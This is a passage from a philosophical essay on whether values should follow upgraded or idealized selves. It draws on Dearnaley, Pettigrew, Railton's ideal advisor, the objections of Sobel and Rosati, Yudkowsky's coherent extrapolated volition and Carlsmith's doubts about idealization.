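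She could also stay close to people who hadn't changed. An old friend may notice before she does that she has become cold. An upload could wake a copy of herself from before the first upgrade and ask what it thought, but the copy would be a person, and being woken every few years only to judge her would be a sad life.

All these protections also block improvements. A standard that never changes protects the original self's mistakes along with everything else. For example, a slave trader in 1750 who came to hate slavery would have met objections from most of his old friends, and from his earlier self if that self could have been consulted.

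### When people can edit human nature

Dearnaley thinks the problem becomes far worse once people can edit the biology that now keeps their values roughly in place. Cultures differ a great deal, but their members have always shared most of their genes. Genetic engineering, better drugs and brain implants could let people change almost anything about what they want. Dearnaley writes mainly about AI systems designed to give people whatever they value, and compares them to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane mounted on the car. The car's motion affects the vane, so its destination has little to do with the wind.

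The first edits would probably be attractive. Dearnaley imagines that psychopathy turns out to be mostly genetic and parents can prevent it in their children. Psychopaths are perhaps 2% to 4% of people, and nearly everyone else would vote for the treatment. Afterwards nobody would be left to speak for the minority's values. Dearnaley expects this to happen and favours it on balance, with some unease. Another edit would leave people unable to think of their enemies as less than human unless those enemies had started it, which might prevent many wars.

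A long enough series of such edits might produce beings whose values hardly overlap with ours. Dearnaley compares this to a random walk through a space with many dimensions. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. The chance is only about 34% in three dimensions and about 19% in four. The comparison is loose, because people don't choose their values at random. But the later beings would have no reason to return to our values, and taking smaller steps would only delay the divergence, as the table shows.

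*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, also by Dearnaley, looks for an anchor in the values that humans evolved. Some of these don't suit modern life, such as the craving for sugar and fat, which evolved when both were scarce. Dearnaley would let people correct such mismatches by asking what they would want if they were wiser and better informed, but perhaps only within a certain distance of their starting values. One commenter objects that evolved human nature also includes ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for everybody is a late and unusual development. Anchoring to evolved values would therefore strongly favor keeping the slave trader's values as they are.

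Another of Dearnaley's readers proposes the simpler rule that learning facts should change only people's instrumental values. If a man despises foreigners because he thinks they have no feelings, and then gets to know some, he corrects a mistake and his deepest values stay the same. On this view, people should welcome changes of that kind and forbid the rest. Dearnaley answers that people often can't say which of their values are intrinsic. This is a serious problem for promises in particular, because a person may keep them all her life without finding out whether she does it for the consequences.

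### Asking a better-informed self

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains why it isn't obvious that the promise-keeper should let the upgraded woman decide, even though she will know more. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers how likely it is to rain and how much she minds getting wet. But adopting a child or emigrating may change her preferences, so she needs to know whose preferences to consult, those she has now or those she will have later. In a 2019 book, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of the preferences of one's past, present and future selves. If the present woman rates an upgrade at −10 and the upgraded woman would rate it at +20, equal weights give +5 and she should accept. If the present woman's rating counts three times as much, the average is −2.5 and she should refuse. The answer depends on the weights, and the two women will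 probably disagree about those too.

*Ideal-advisor theories* give the better-informed self a more limited role. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, but is dehydrated and would feel worse if he drank it. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, and on Railton's account this is what makes clear fluids good for him. The advisor only has to say what he would want for himself if he were about to be in the actual Lonnie's position, so he doesn't have to be thirsty himself.

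Lonnie's advisor needs one medical fact, but advice about how to live may require knowing what many different lives are like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one mind can't hold all that knowledge at once. For example, part of what it is like to grow up Amish is not knowing the alternatives well, so an advisor who had experienced every other way of life could no longer experience that one properly. Sobel also suggested that a vastly superior advisor might see an ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and might even think its ordinary self would be better off dead.

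Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. To absorb everything relevant, the advisor would need a different memory, a different imagination and perhaps a different character, so the ordinary person might reasonably ask why she should listen. Velleman had argued in 1988 that the same fact can move people differently depending on how they picture it. Doctors and patients are more willing to choose an operation when they hear that 90 patients in 100 survive it than when they hear that 10 die. Since there is no neutral way to imagine a fact vividly, it isn't clear which reaction the perfect advisor should have.

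Yudkowsky applied the idea to the whole of humanity in a 2004 proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. A powerful AI would do whatever we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. The last condition on our improved selves gives our present selves some influence over the result, which more knowledge alone wouldn't. According to Dearnaley's essay, Yudkowsky apparently considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it appeared, but no replacement has won wide acceptance.

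### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith has long been drawn to the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value, but doubts that this view can settle what anyone should do. The ideal self might need a brain the size of a galaxy to take in all the relevant facts. Carlsmith imagines meeting such a self, which wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors but can't explain why to an ordinary human. It says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The self may have seen something wonderful, or something may have gone wrong while it was growing.

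Telling these apart requires knowing which changes to a person count as improvements. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this can't rely on what she would think afterwards to decide whether to read it, because she would then think the novel had shown her the truth.

Each way of choosing how the ideal self should reflect has a problem. The facts alone don't determine whether it should reason in a calm mood or a passionate one, or which books it should read first, though the order might affect its conclusions. A person's present opinions about how to reflect could settle this, but they may be confused, and then nothing would be left to correct them. Asking which procedure her ideal self would recommend is circular. Almost any procedure could be recommended by the self it produces, since even brainwashing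 can leave people grateful for it.

It would help if all reasonable procedures led to the same values. Carlsmith thinks they may at least agree on some things, since hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. A reader adds that deferring to an ideal self is a good bet for someone unsure what she cares about, but that someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for.

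Carlsmith ends by treating improved selves as advisors whom people may choose to trust. One of Carlsmith's favourites is a ghost with unlimited patience that can travel anywhere in space and time but can't understand anything Carlsmith couldn't. It would know exactly how a decision affected a stranger on the other side of the world. Carlsmith trusts the imagined advisors less as they become stranger and more powerful.

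### An advisor without the limits

Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to any advisor very different from the person it advises. If human values depend on bounded cognition, an advisor with more knowledge and faster thought raises a further problem, because those same improvements might remove what the person wanted advice about.

Railton's version still works well for everyday promises. An advisor with the powers of Hare's archangel would know that the promise-keeper can't foresee everything and that she reasons badly on a Friday night when she has a party to go to. So it would want her to stick to her rule, even though it needs no such rule itself.

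A problem arises when she asks whether to become like the advisor. Suppose it tells her that she won't miss her attachment to promises, because it doesn't miss that attachment itself. If she kept promises only as a shortcut to good consequences, the advisor is right, and it has corrected a mistake about means, just as Lonnie's advisor did. If she has come to care about keeping her word for its own sake, the advisor has lost something she still has, and its not missing it is part of the loss. To know which is true, she would have to know what she values for its own sake, which is one of the things she hoped the advisor could tell her.

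Even Carlsmith's ghost isn't a neutral judge of this. It is no cleverer than a human, but with unlimited time and a pencil it could do all the calculating that, on Millidge's account, people use moral rules to avoid.

She might learn more from several advisors who each lacked a different limit. Suppose the one with perfect memory and the one with unlimited attention both still cared about her friend, and the one with unlimited time to calculate didn't. She would then know which upgrade to be most careful about. Their disagreement wouldn't show which was right, since the calculating one might have noticed something the others had missed. But she could ask it for its reasons. If it told her that her friend had been lying to her for years, she could check, and she might well change her mind about him. If it could say only that friendship no longer interested it, she would have learned only about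 the upgrade's effects.
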